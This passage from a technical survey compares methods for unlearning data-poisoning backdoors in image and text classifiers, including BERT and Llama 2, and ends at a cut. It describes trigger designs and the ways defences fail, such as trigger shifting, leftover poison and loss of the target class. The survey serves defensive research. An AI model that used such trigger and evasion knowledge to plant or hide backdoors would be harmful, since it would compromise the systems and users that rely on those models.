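This works only if a small group of weights carries the backdoor. Goel and colleagues checked this by comparing the trigger with a manipulation that swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. A few weights had ratios as high as 800 for the trigger, but none reached 200 for the swapped labels, and SSD did not improve the network in the second case.

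The loss of almost nine points on CIFAR-10 is large. SSD's results were also very sensitive to its settings, and Goel and colleagues chose the best of fifty combinations of settings for each experiment. They scored each combination by averaging its accuracy on held-out data with the share of found images whose predicted label changed. SSD's repaired networks also classified many of the poisoned training images correctly, so a developer could use such a network to propose the true labels that relabelling needs.

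SCRUB did much better on PCam, a set of lymph-node scans, and worked when a smaller share of the poisoned images had been identified. PCam has only two classes (tumour or no tumour), so moving a scan away from the wrong label leaves only the right one.

### Potion

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, set out to reduce SSD's damage and to choose its settings without knowing how much poison there is. Potion keeps SSD's rule for selecting and shrinking weights but changes how it scores their importance. SSD's score depends on the probability of each image's recorded label. Potion ignores labels and measures how strongly a weight affects the length of the network's output vector:

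$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f_\theta(x_k)\rVert_2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

An earlier variant, loss-free SSD, used the square of the length. The derivative of the square is $2\lVert f\rVert$ times the derivative of the length, so squaring gives more influence to images with large outputs. Schoepf and colleagues argue that this spreads out the scores and produces more values near zero, which cause problems because SSD divides by the training-set score. Suppose a network weight has a score of 0.02 on the forget set and a true score of 0.01 on the training set. The ratio is 2, which is below a selection weight of 10, so SSD leaves the network weight unchanged. If a noisy estimate puts the training-set score at 0.001, the ratio becomes 20 and SSD shrinks a weight that the network needs for ordinary pictures.

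Choosing the selection weight is hard because accuracy on the leftover data is misleading. If unlearning works perfectly in the example, the network will assign the 400 missed images to their true classes. About 360 of these answers will differ from the attacker's labels (the other 40 or so images really belong to the target class), so accuracy on the leftover data will fall by 0.7 percentage points. A developer who didn't know about the missed poison would mistake this drop for damage to the network and choose a gentler setting.

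Potion therefore looks only at the images in the forget set. It begins with a setting that changes few weights and becomes more aggressive in small steps, each time measuring how often the network still gives the found images the attacker's label. It stops once

$$\text{Acc}_{D_f}(\theta)<\rho\,\text{Acc}_{D_f}(\theta_0),\qquad \rho=0.2$$

where $\text{Acc}_{D_f}$ is accuracy on the forget set by the attacker's labels. The threshold is above zero because a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images really are in the target class. The only way to reach zero would be to make the network misclassify them. When Schoepf and colleagues tried thresholds below about 10%, the networks did suffer damage, and at 50% or more the search stopped before it had removed the backdoor.

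They repeated Goel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments and reported the percentage of poison "healed". This is the network's accuracy on triggered test images, judged by their true labels, as a percentage of the accuracy of a network retrained with all the poison removed. A score of 100% means that the network classifies triggered images as accurately as one never trained on the poison.

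| Method | Poison healed | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.24% | 0 |
| Retraining | 40.68% | +0.04 points |
| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68 |
| SSD with Potion's search | 87.52% | −3.76 |
| Loss-free SSD with Potion's search | 92.49% | −2.62 |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 |

Without unlearning, healing is about 18% rather than zero, because a poisoned network still classifies some triggered images correctly, including those that belong to the target class. Potion closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and full healing, SSD 80% and retraining 27%. Retraining's average of 40.68% overstates how well it works when only some of the poisoned images are known, because one of the ten discovery rates averaged is 100%, where retraining healed 99.99%. The average over the other nine is about 34%.

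Removing the square from the importance score added only 1.2 points of healing, but it nearly halved the drop in accuracy. Most of the extra healing came from the search and the loss-free score that Foster and colleagues had already developed.

The developers also gave each method a single poisoned image. SSD had no effect, while Potion healed 68% on average, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. With every poisoned image known, Potion healed 94.5%, hardly more than its average over all discovery rates. Since no poisoned images were missing in that case, the remaining five or six points probably come from the method itself, which either leaves part of the backdoor in place or harms the network's ability to classify triggered images correctly.

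Potion took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, compared with 141 for retraining.

#### Three kinds of trigger

Schoepf and colleagues then applied Potion, with the same settings, to a vision transformer, a different type of network. They tested three triggers: the white patch in its usual corner, the same patch in a random corner of each image, and a sine wave over the whole image with an amplitude of 10% of the maximum pixel value. They used ImageNet-1K and Imagenette, a subset with ten easily distinguished classes. The table shows the percentage of poison healed, and the last column gives the share of the gap between no unlearning and 100% that Potion closed.

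| Dataset and trigger | No unlearning | Retraining | Potion | Gap closed by Potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 12.6% | 25.8% | 97.3% | 97% |
| Imagenette, patch in random corner | 56.3% | 65.4% | 97.7% | 95% |
| Imagenette, sine wave | 14.3% | 26.2% | 80.8% | 78% |
| ImageNet-1K, fixed patch | 11.0% | 39.8% | 70.8% | 67% |
| ImageNet-1K, patch in random corner | 53.8% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 93% |
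| ImageNet-1K, sine wave | 43.9% | 65.1% | 68.0% | 43% |

The sine wave was the hardest trigger to remove on both datasets. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that a network can separate a distinct part of the picture more easily than a pattern mixed into all of it. This fits the expectation that a patch is easier to unlearn than a whole-image trigger, but the sine wave may have been harder to remove because it changes the image more. The transformer takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. If the patch still covered 0.3% of the image, turning it from mid-grey to white would be a change with a Euclidean size of about 11, compared with about 27 for the sine wave.

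The backdoor triggered by a patch in a random corner looks easy to remove because it was weak to begin with. Before removal, the networks still classified triggered images correctly at more than half the rate of a clean network. When the developers had only one poisoned image, no method removed this backdoor at all, which is unsurprising, since one image shows the patch in only one corner.

### Why a trigger differs from random label errors

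When few of the corrupted images have been found, retraining fails badly for triggers but does much less harm if the missed images merely have wrong labels. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain this difference by classifying corrupted data according to its discovery rate (the share of corrupted images that have been found) and its statistical regularity (how much the corrupted images have in common).

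They suggest measuring regularity with a consistency score. For a corrupted image $x$ with false label $y$, the score is

$$C(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_n\,\mathbb{E}_{D\subseteq D_m,\,|D|=n}\Big[P\big(f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\})=y\big)\Big]$$

The score is how often networks trained on samples of $n$ corrupted images, always excluding $(x,y)$, still give $x$ its false label. A triggered image scores high because the networks learn the same rule from the other triggered images. A cat mislabelled as a truck scores low, since a network learns nothing about that cat from a frog mislabelled as a ship.

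If the 400 missed images in the earlier example had random false labels, a retrained network might memorise all 400 mistakes, but this would affect its predictions on few unseen pictures. If the images carry a trigger instead, the network learns a rule that applies to any picture with the trigger, including all 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the target class once someone stamps the trigger on them.

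Regularity also affects where the network stores what it has learned. A rule about a trigger may depend on a small group of weights, as Goel and colleagues' importance ratios suggest, and Potion can find and shrink those weights. Unrelated label errors probably involve many different weights. Potion's stopping rule then makes the method increasingly aggressive, and the network breaks down before it forgets the errors.

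REM tries to handle both cases by giving the corruption somewhere else to go. It has four steps:

1. It adds new neurons with random weights to the trained network.
2. It removes the known corruption from the original neurons, using a modified form of gradient ascent on the forget set alone. This lowers ordinary accuracy.
3. It repairs the accuracy by training on all the data, including the missed corruption. Each image uses all of the original neurons but only a random fifth of the new ones. The images in the forget set all share the same fifth. An extra part of the loss keeps the original neurons from relearning the forget set.
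4. It deletes the new neurons.

The shared fifth of the new neurons is meant to carry the corruption, because the triggered images that were found all train it to link the trigger with the target class. A missed triggered image has its own random fifth, which on average contains a fifth of these shared neurons. The trigger can therefore already produce the target class through the new neurons, so training pushes the original neurons less strongly to relearn the link. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues think masks with more overlap would improve REM further.

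In a test on one trigger at a discovery rate of 50%, the original neurons gave the attacker's label to 99.0% of the corrupted images before unlearning. After five passes, this fell to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. With its new neurons switched on, the network still reproduced the attacker's labels.

Their main comparison on CIFAR-10 used 1,000 corrupted images of three kinds: random label errors, swaps between two classes, and a trigger. The figures below are averages over all three kinds and ten discovery rates. Unlike in *Potion*, "healed" here means accuracy on the corrupted training images, measured against their true labels, with no adjustment for what a clean network would achieve.

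| Method | Healed | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Bad Teacher | 46.2% | 90.2% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion's poor result comes from the label errors and swaps. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues say Potion excels on the trigger, so the averages don't show that REM is better at removing backdoors. They mainly support using REM when a developer has found bad data and can't tell whether an attack or careless labelling caused it.

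REM's result also depends on the size of the network. The table shows results for a network with half the usual capacity. With full capacity, REM healed only 65.4%, though it still did better than the other methods. A larger network has more room to memorise random errors. Shrinking the network did not help against the trigger, which the network learns like any other useful pattern. In a test of a vision transformer on photographs of house numbers, REM again had the best combined score for healing and clean accuracy, at 73.3, compared with 67.1 for gradient ascent and 56.4 for retraining.

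### Failures even with all the poison known

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) reports that unlearning failed even when each method was given every poisoned image and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The image classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 2.5% of the training images poisoned.

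None of the three attacks on it used a visible trigger. In all of them the attacker makes small changes to training images and leaves the labels correct. A targeted attack, called Witches' Brew, makes the network misclassify particular test images that the attacker has chosen and does not alter. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy in general. A Gaussian attack adds random noise $\xi$ of standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to each poisoned image. The noise has almost no effect on the network's answers, but it leaves a trace that the team could measure:

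$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

Here $x$ is the image without the noise $\xi$, and $g$ is the direction in which changing $x$ would most increase the loss. Over many images, $I$ averages zero if the network was not trained on the noisy images, and more than zero if it was. Perfect unlearning would bring the average back to zero.

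No method fully removed the targeted or the Gaussian poison while preserving accuracy, though training with added noise came closest on the Gaussian poison. Gradient ascent had some effect on both but lowered test accuracy by well over ten points. Against the indiscriminate attack, several methods recovered much of the lost accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images, the poisoned network's test accuracy was 69.6%. Ten passes of ordinary training on the clean data raised it to 86.7%, and SCRUB raised it to 84.2%. Training a new network, also for ten passes, reached 89.2%, so unlearning saved no computation.

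Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned images move a network's weights further than ordinary images do, so undoing their effect takes more updates than the budget allows. They found evidence for this in a simplified setting where they retrained only a classifier on top of fixed features.

These failures are compatible with the successes of SSD and Potion on triggers. Witches' Brew images share no mark that could activate a rule on new pictures, so a small group of weights is less likely to be responsible. Their labels are also correct, so relabelling has nothing to fix and gradient ascent trains the network away from right answers. The study did not test SSD, Potion or REM, the methods that did best with partly known poison. SCRUB did poorly in Goel and colleagues' trigger experiments too.

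The two groups of studies also set different standards. Backdoor researchers usually test whether the trigger still changes the network's answers, whereas the Gaussian test detects a trace that changes hardly any, so a network could pass the first test and fail the second. Retraining also did better than Potion on triggers when all the poison was known, scoring 99.99% against 94.5%. When the developer has found all the poisoned images, retraining remains the better choice for anyone who has the resources for it. In a January 2026 revision of their study, Pawelczyk and colleagues write that unlearning methods show some promise but "currently provide limited benefit over retraining".

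*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, tested a backdoor attack with 5,000 poisoned images and an attack that only falsified labels. Both tests again used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and all the poisoned data was known. It found that the success of removal can vary significantly with the type and setting of the attack. *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that residual influence is also a problem in networks that generate images.

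Developers who accept deletion requests from outsiders face a further risk. Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) point out in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* that malicious requests can do harm even when the images to be deleted are clean.

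## Gradient ascent and the wrong answers it can leave behind

Goel and colleagues counted a repair as successful only if the network gave triggered images their true labels. Most tests of gradient ascent use an easier standard and check only whether the attack success rate (ASR) falls. The ASR can fall while the network still mislabels triggered images, because ascent uses only the attacker's label. If that label is "speed limit" and the picture shows a stop sign, ascent penalises "speed limit", but its loss does not favour "stop" over any other answer.

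For example, a network might classify signs as stop, yield or speed limit. The attacker stamps a trigger on stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The defender applies gradient ascent and then tests the network on 1,000 triggered stop signs.

| | Labelled speed limit (target) | Labelled yield | Labelled stop (correct) | ASR | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 990 | 7 | 3 | 99% | 0.3% |
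| After | 10 | 960 | 30 | 1% | 3% |

The trigger still makes the network misread almost every stop sign, even though the removal is nearly perfect as measured by ASR. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this trigger shifting in *Don't Shift the Trigger*.

If a network gives every triggered image the same label, its accuracy on those images depends on the mix of classes in the test set. If half of the triggered images were yield signs, a network that always answered "yield" would score 50%. With ten equally common classes and the target class left out, a network that always gave one of the other nine labels would score 11%.

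### Why one wrong class can take over

Chapagain and colleagues explain the effect through the gradient of the loss. Let $z_k$ be the score that the network gives class $k$, and $p_k$ the probability computed from the scores. If ascent could adjust the scores directly, a step of size $\eta$ would change them by

$$\Delta z_{y^*}=-\eta\,(1-p_{y^*}),\qquad \Delta z_k=+\eta\,p_k\quad(k\neq y^*)$$

Gradient ascent lowers the score of the target class $y^*$ and raises the score of every other class in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of these other classes therefore gains the most, which widens its lead over the rest.

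Suppose the classifier initially gives a triggered stop sign probabilities of 90% for speed limit, 7% for yield and 3% for stop. If the defender takes many small ascent steps until speed limit falls to 1%, yield rises to about 96.4% and stop falls slightly, to 2.6%. If the starting values for yield and stop were swapped, the same steps would raise stop to about 96.4%. Real ascent changes weights that many images share, so its path is less regular, but the example shows that success depends on which class was second most likely at the start. That class may often be the correct one, since the rest of the picture still shows a stop sign and training on the retain set supports the right answer.

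The same gradient shows why ascent tends to overshoot. The push on the target score is proportional to $1-p_{y^*}$, which is 0.01 when the network is 99% sure of the target class and 0.99 when that probability has fallen to 1%. Ascent therefore pushes hardest after the backdoor has stopped working. With relabelling, the push towards the correct class fades as the network becomes sure of it.

Zhao and colleagues prove that with only two classes, pushing an image away from one class is the same as pushing it towards the other. Gradient ascent on the attacker's relabelled images therefore pushes them towards their true class, but the trigger can then cause the model to predict that class. As a result, an image that belongs to the target class may get the wrong label when someone adds the trigger. A careful ASR test would miss this error because it leaves out target-class images.

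### Robust Gradient Ascent

Zhao and colleagues studied text classifiers, not image classifiers. Their triggers were the string "mn", a fixed sentence such as "I watch this 3D movie", and a rare sentence structure. The classifiers were two small language models, BERT and DistilBERT, and a larger one, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. To detect shifting, they added the trigger to test texts from every class, including the target class, and compared the accuracy with that of a model retrained on clean data.

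Their remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA), reduces the strength of the ascent as unlearning proceeds. In outline, its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]-\lambda_t\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y^*)]+\beta\,R(\theta,\theta_{\text{base}})$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the changing strength and $R$ penalises distance from a clean base model. To see why a shrinking weight helps, suppose $\lambda_t$ were equal to the target probability. The push on the target score would then be proportional to $p_{y^*}(1-p_{y^*})$. At a target probability of 1%, that is 0.0099 instead of 0.99, a hundredth of the push from plain ascent. Hoang's schedule for images went the other way, with an ascent weight that grew fourfold during unlearning.

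The last part of the loss may be harder to apply to image classifiers. Someone who fine-tunes a language model usually has the public model they started from, but an image classifier trained from scratch on poisoned data has no clean earlier version.

Zhao and colleagues report that RGA removed backdoors consistently and kept clean accuracy high. In their comparison, Chapagain and colleagues tested it on BERT with AG News, a set of news stories in four topics. The repaired model correctly classified 87.8% of texts containing a trigger phrase, compared with 89.3% for a retrained model. AG News has two wrong topics besides the attacker's target that the trigger could have shifted predictions to, so this is good evidence that little shifting took place.

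RGA did less well on SST-2, a set of film reviews that are either positive or negative. With the same kind of trigger, BERT gave the target label to only 3.6% of triggered reviews from the other class. Text researchers call this share the label flip rate, which is an ASR that leaves out the target class. But accuracy over all triggered reviews was 84.9%, against 89.4% after retraining. If the two classes are equally common, the repaired model was right on 96% of triggered reviews outside the target class but only about 73% of those inside it, probably because the trigger now pushed some reviews away from the target label.

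Negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method that treats the triggered answers as behaviour to avoid, is a more extreme case in the same table. On Llama 2 with the sentence-structure trigger, it left a label flip rate of 6.0% but a triggered accuracy of only 66.9%, compared with 79.0% for retraining. By the same calculation, the model was right on about 40% of the triggered reviews in the target class. Triggered accuracy varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so the failure may have occurred in only some of them.

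### Training the network to ignore the trigger

Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), the method that Chapagain and colleagues propose, doesn't use ascent. It takes a clean text $x$, inserts the trigger to make $x^t$, and trains the model to treat the two alike. Write $p$ and $q$ for the class probabilities of $x$ and $x^t$, and $h$ and $h^t$ for the model's internal features. The loss is

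$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]+\lambda_1\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)]+\lambda_2\mathbb{E}[1-\cos(h,h^t)]+\lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2$$

The first part preserves ordinary accuracy. The KL divergences measure how much the trigger changes the output, and they are zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical. The cosine part measures how much the trigger changes the direction of the internal features, and the last part limits how far the weights move from their poisoned values. Chapagain and colleagues set $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to 1, 0.1 and 0.05 in every experiment.

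The loss penalises any change in the output, including a shift to a new wrong class. By Pinsker's inequality, if $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the trigger can move at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ of the probability between classes. For $\varepsilon=0.02$, that is 10 percentage points. This bound applies only to text pairs that meet the condition, and training can't ensure that every possible pair does.

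The defender has to know the trigger well enough to insert it. Chapagain and colleagues estimated it from the poisoned training data with CUBE, a detection method that groups texts by their internal features and flags small, tight clusters. They then looked for words, phrases or sentence structures that were unusually common in the flagged texts. They did not measure how many poisoned texts CUBE found, or how well TICU would work if the trigger were known exactly.

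They tested five language models, three datasets and three kinds of text trigger, making 45 combinations. In each, they compared TICU with the best of three rivals: plain ascent, RGA and negative preference optimisation. Plain ascent was never the best rival. TICU came closer than the best rival to the triggered accuracy of a retrained model in 30 of the 45 cases, but had the lower label flip rate in only 17. In the Llama 2 example above, TICU's label flip rate was 20.0%, more than three times that of negative preference optimisation. Its triggered accuracy, however, was 79.4%, almost the same as after retraining, so choosing by label flip rate alone would have meant picking the worse repair.

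TICU did not always work. On AG News with the Mistral model and the sentence-structure trigger, triggered accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% after retraining, and the model still gave the target label to 69% of texts from other classes. RGA did no better. At least one result is probably a misprint. On a two-class set of social media posts, the reported label flip rate is 60.3% and the triggered accuracy is 95.3%, which could both be right only if fewer than 8% of the posts were outside the target class.

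Removing the penalty on weight movement did the most harm, in one case raising the label flip rate from 9% to 41%. Chapagain and colleagues take this as proof that the penalty prevents trigger shifting. But the label flip rate counts only answers in the original target class, so the increase shows that more of the old backdoor survived but not whether the trigger also shifted.

### What is known about shifting in images

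The gradient argument applies to any classifier that uses cross-entropy, including image classifiers. It is much less clear how often shifting happens in them, because studies of gradient ascent on images rarely report which wrong labels remain.

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a typical example. One step of its method applies gradient ascent to poisoned images it has identified, with the same kind of weighted penalty as BaEraser. On CIFAR-10, the full method left an ASR of 1.4% for BadNets and 0.6% for a blended picture, with clean accuracy above 92%. The paper does not report accuracy on triggered images, so the low ASR could also mean that the trigger now leads to a different wrong label. The method also fine-tunes the network on altered images with correct labels, which should make this less likely.

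Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, give indirect evidence. They applied ascent to clean CIFAR-10 images to expose the units involved in a backdoor, and planned to restore the network afterwards. After two passes, test accuracy had fallen from 88.8% to 4.2%. This is below the 10% expected from random guessing, which confirms that ascent can teach an image classifier to avoid the correct class. However, the images had no trigger, and the team did not report whether the wrong answers fell mostly in one class.

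*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* reports that ascent was highly effective at removing backdoors from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when the defender had real triggered images. With only reconstructed triggers, ascent often overshot and lowered clean accuracy. These results support stopping early, or weakening the ascent as RGA does, though they concern general damage rather than a shift to a new class.

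In the comparison by Dunnett and colleagues, some repairs lowered the ASR but failed to restore the right labels. Shifting could also explain this result, but so could a network that scatters its answers over many classes, and both explanations fit equally well.

Image classifiers often have more classes than the text classifiers in these studies, so triggered images may be less likely to all shift to a single class after ascent. The second most likely class may be "dog" for a triggered cat and "car" for a triggered truck. But the trigger looks the same in every image. If one class ranks second slightly more often than the others, ascent strengthens the link between the trigger and that class, which can widen its lead. A small experiment on CIFAR-10 could settle this by counting the labels that triggered images receive after ascent.

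### Losing the target class

Gradient ascent can also damage the network's recognition of genuine target-class images. The last layer of a typical network computes each score as $z_k=w_k\cdot h+b_k$, where $h$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract. An ascent step on a triggered image with features $h^t$ subtracts $\eta(1-p_{y^*})h^t$ from $w_{y^*}$ and $\eta(1-p_{y^*})$ from $b_{y^*}$. The target score of any other image, with features $h$, then changes by

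$$-\eta\,(1-p_{y^*})\,(h\cdot h^t+1)$$

In a ResNet, the features at this point are never negative, so every image loses some of its target score, and those that share the most features with the triggered images lose the most. These are likely to include genuine target-class images, because when Niu and colleagues plotted the features of a backdoored network, the triggered images lay close to the target class. Training on the retain set has to reverse this drop in score.

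*Ascent Fails to Forget* makes a similar argument about unlearning in general. The forget set and the retain set are statistically related, but ascent methods rely on a defender being able to change the network's behaviour on one without affecting the other. When the forget set is chosen at random, making the network worse on it inevitably harms test performance.

The clearest measurements for images come from Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*. Their own method needs no gradients. It runs a few hundred triggered images through the network, records the average response $a$ of each unit in the later half of the layers, and multiplies the matching weights by

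$$1-0.5\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the responses in that layer. Weights with an average response stay the same. A response two standard deviations above the mean sets the weight to zero, and one standard deviation below it makes the weight 1.5 times as large. The edit takes less than a second.

Triggered images also activate the units that represent the target class, so the edit suppresses those too. The team tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a white patch as the trigger, "bird" as the target class and a poison rate of 5%. The table includes BaEraser, which uses gradient ascent and had access to the true trigger in this test, and a method that trains the network to respond the same way to clean and triggered images.

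| Network | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on clean birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 94.5% | 70.5% | 61.4% |
| Edited | 0.0% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| Edited and repaired | 9.8% | 59.9% | 42.1% |
| BaEraser, 500 images | 3.8% | 59.5% | 33.0% |
| BaEraser, 5,000 images | 2.0% | 41.8% | 14.8% |
| Matching responses, 5,000 images | 5.3% | 69.6% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean images | 6.0% | 52.6% | 33.9% |
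| Retrained without poison | 4.0% | 70.3% | 60.6% |

The edited network never recognised a bird, although its overall accuracy fell by only five points. Average accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 71.5% to 72.8%, probably because the network no longer mistook other animals for birds. The ASR of zero was a warning sign, since a network retrained without poison still labelled 4% of triggered images as birds.

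With 500 images, BaEraser lowered accuracy by 28 points on birds and by an average of 9 points on the other classes. Gradient ascent is probably not the only cause, because plain fine-tuning on clean images also lowered accuracy by 28 points on birds and 17 on the rest. Accuracy on birds may simply drop more easily than accuracy on other classes when a network gets worse.

Matching the network's responses to clean and triggered images nearly preserved its accuracy on bird images. This method resembles the feature part of TICU's loss, so the result offers some evidence that TICU's approach could work on images. The matching method needed plenty of data, though. With 500 images instead of 5,000, the ASR was still 87%.

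#### The repair step

To recover accuracy on the target class, Hsieh and colleagues fine-tune the edited network for one pass on the clean images and one pass on the same images with the trigger added. The result depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At 0.0001, both the ASR and accuracy on birds stayed at zero. At 0.001, accuracy on birds recovered to 47%, but the ASR rose to 18%. At 0.01, the setting in the table, accuracy on birds was 42% and the ASR was 10%. Judging by the retrained network, about four points of that ASR are ordinary mistakes, so the rest probably came from the backdoor.

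Repair worked best on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where accuracy on the target digit rose from zero to 96% and the ASR stayed below 1%. On CINIC-10, a larger set of small photographs, repair left the network with 10% accuracy, no better than chance for ten classes.

Hsieh and colleagues also tried the method without knowledge of the trigger, using only clean images for both the edit and the repair. On a VGG-16 network, the edit reduced the ASR from 96% to zero, but accuracy on birds also fell to zero. The repair then raised accuracy on birds to 58% and the ASR to 92%. Apparently, the edit had stopped the network from predicting "bird" at all but had not removed the link between the trigger and that prediction.

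#### Differences between triggers

The team compared eight triggers: six patches, including a white one and one of random noise, an invisible pattern, and Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct. They rated each repair by a single score,

$$\left(1-\frac{\text{ASR after}}{\text{ASR before}}\right)\times\frac{\text{clean accuracy after}}{\text{clean accuracy of a retrained network}}$$

When the defender knew the trigger, editing scored between 91% and 95% on seven of the triggers and 47% on Narcissus. BaEraser's scores varied much more with the pattern, from 37% on one patch to 90% on the noise patch. Matching responses scored 95% on the white patch but 53% on the noise patch, which was among its hardest triggers even though it was BaEraser's easiest. The poison rates and opacities also differed between triggers, so the patterns alone may not explain the gaps.

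Editing scores similarly on all seven backdoors, but it may not remove them all cleanly. The score leaves out accuracy on the target class, and the 93% for the white patch matches the score of the unrepaired network that recognised no birds. A method that disables the target class will lower the ASR whatever the trigger looks like. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives too little weight to the complete loss of one class.

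### Measurements that reveal the damage

The table gives four possible outcomes of unlearning for a hypothetical ten-class network with 90% clean accuracy and errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. The test images come from the nine classes other than the target, and each carries the trigger.

| Outcome | ASR | Accuracy on triggered images | Share of triggered images given the most common label | Clean accuracy on the target class |
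|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor removed | 1% | 90% | 11% | 90% |
| Trigger shifted to "frog" | 1% | 11% | 99% | 90% |
| Triggered images labelled at random | 1% | 11% | 11% | 90% |
| Target class lost | 0% | 90% | 11% | 0% |

Accuracy on triggered images, measured against their true labels, shows that the network is wrong when it shifts to "frog", but can't distinguish that shift from random answers. Telling them apart requires the full distribution of predicted labels. Niu and colleagues plotted this distribution for a different purpose, using 10,000 images altered just enough to cause mistakes. A backdoored network gave more than 40% of them the target label, while a clean network spread them almost evenly across the labels. The same plot for triggered images after unlearning would show whether a new target class had emerged.

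The researcher should also add the trigger to target-class images and report accuracy on them separately, because shifting in a two-class problem appears only in these images. The researcher should compare all these figures with those from an unpoisoned network. In the text experiments, even the retrained models classified only 74% to 79% of the restructured film reviews correctly, so part of the loss came from the changed sentences rather than the backdoor.

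A defender can detect loss of the target class only by measuring accuracy on clean images separately for each class. If classes are equally common, losing one entirely lowers overall accuracy by at most 10 points with ten classes and at most 0.1 points with 1,000. A defender who doesn't know the target class can check every class, and an unusual drop in one may identify it. When Hsieh and colleagues edited backdoored CIFAR-10 networks using only clean images, the class whose accuracy collapsed was the true target 80% of the time.

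## Coloured polygons and colour filters in the TrojAI models

Aramandla had only one network for each trigger at each poison rate, so chance could explain many of the differences between triggers. The TrojAI research programme built thousands of backdoored networks. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models and extended it in 2022 to removing them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives a total of 19,264 trained models, about half of them with a backdoor. Roughly 6,800 of the models classify images.

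### How the triggers varied

NIST, the US standards agency, made the training pictures by pasting invented traffic signs onto photographs of roads. To poison a picture, it added a polygon to the sign and changed the label. In the first set of 1,000 networks, described in NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, each polygon had between 3 and 12 sides and a single random colour, and covered about 6% or 20% of the sign.

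The second set, described in NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, added colour filters. Some networks had a polygon as the trigger, and others had one of five Instagram-style filters (Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster). A filter recolours the whole picture, for instance by giving it a sepia tone. The third set, described in NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, kept these triggers, but its networks were also trained to resist small hostile changes to their input. In the fourth set, announced in *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020), a network could have several triggers, and a trigger could depend on a condition.

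Colour could be one of these conditions. Reese and colleagues describe polygons that change the label only when they are a certain colour, such as red. Other polygons work only in a certain place, or only on signs of a certain class. A colour condition could make relabelling less effective. Suppose a defender reconstructs the right polygon in the wrong colour and stamps it on clean images. The network already classifies the stamped images correctly, so the loss is close to zero, training hardly changes the weights, and the red polygon would probably still change the label afterwards.

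With hundreds of backdoored networks in each set, it should be possible to separate the effects of shape, size and colour. NIST recorded the number of sides and the colour of every polygon. For the first set, it published plots of detection difficulty against polygon size, network design and the share of target-class images that were poisoned. None of the three had a clear effect on detection. The plots don't cover shape or colour, and they don't measure how hard the backdoors are to remove.

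### How TrojAI scored removal

In a removal round, NIST gave each team's program a network without saying whether it had a backdoor, sometimes along with a few images. The program returned a repaired network, and NIST tested it on clean and triggered images that the team had never seen. Teams could also add a step that inspected or altered each image before classification. The main score, called fidelity, is the one that Hsieh and colleagues used, except that it compares clean accuracy with the network's own accuracy before the repair instead of a retrained network's:

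$$F=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

Here Acc is clean accuracy. A repair that cuts the ASR from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81% scores $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. For a network with no backdoor, the first factor is 1, so the score measures only how much accuracy the repair preserved.

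Fidelity can therefore also stay high when a network loses the target class. If a 25-class network with perfect accuracy stopped recognising one class altogether, it would still score 0.96 if its ASR fell to zero.

The image round of June 2024 used 24 hidden test networks. Reese and colleagues report these results:

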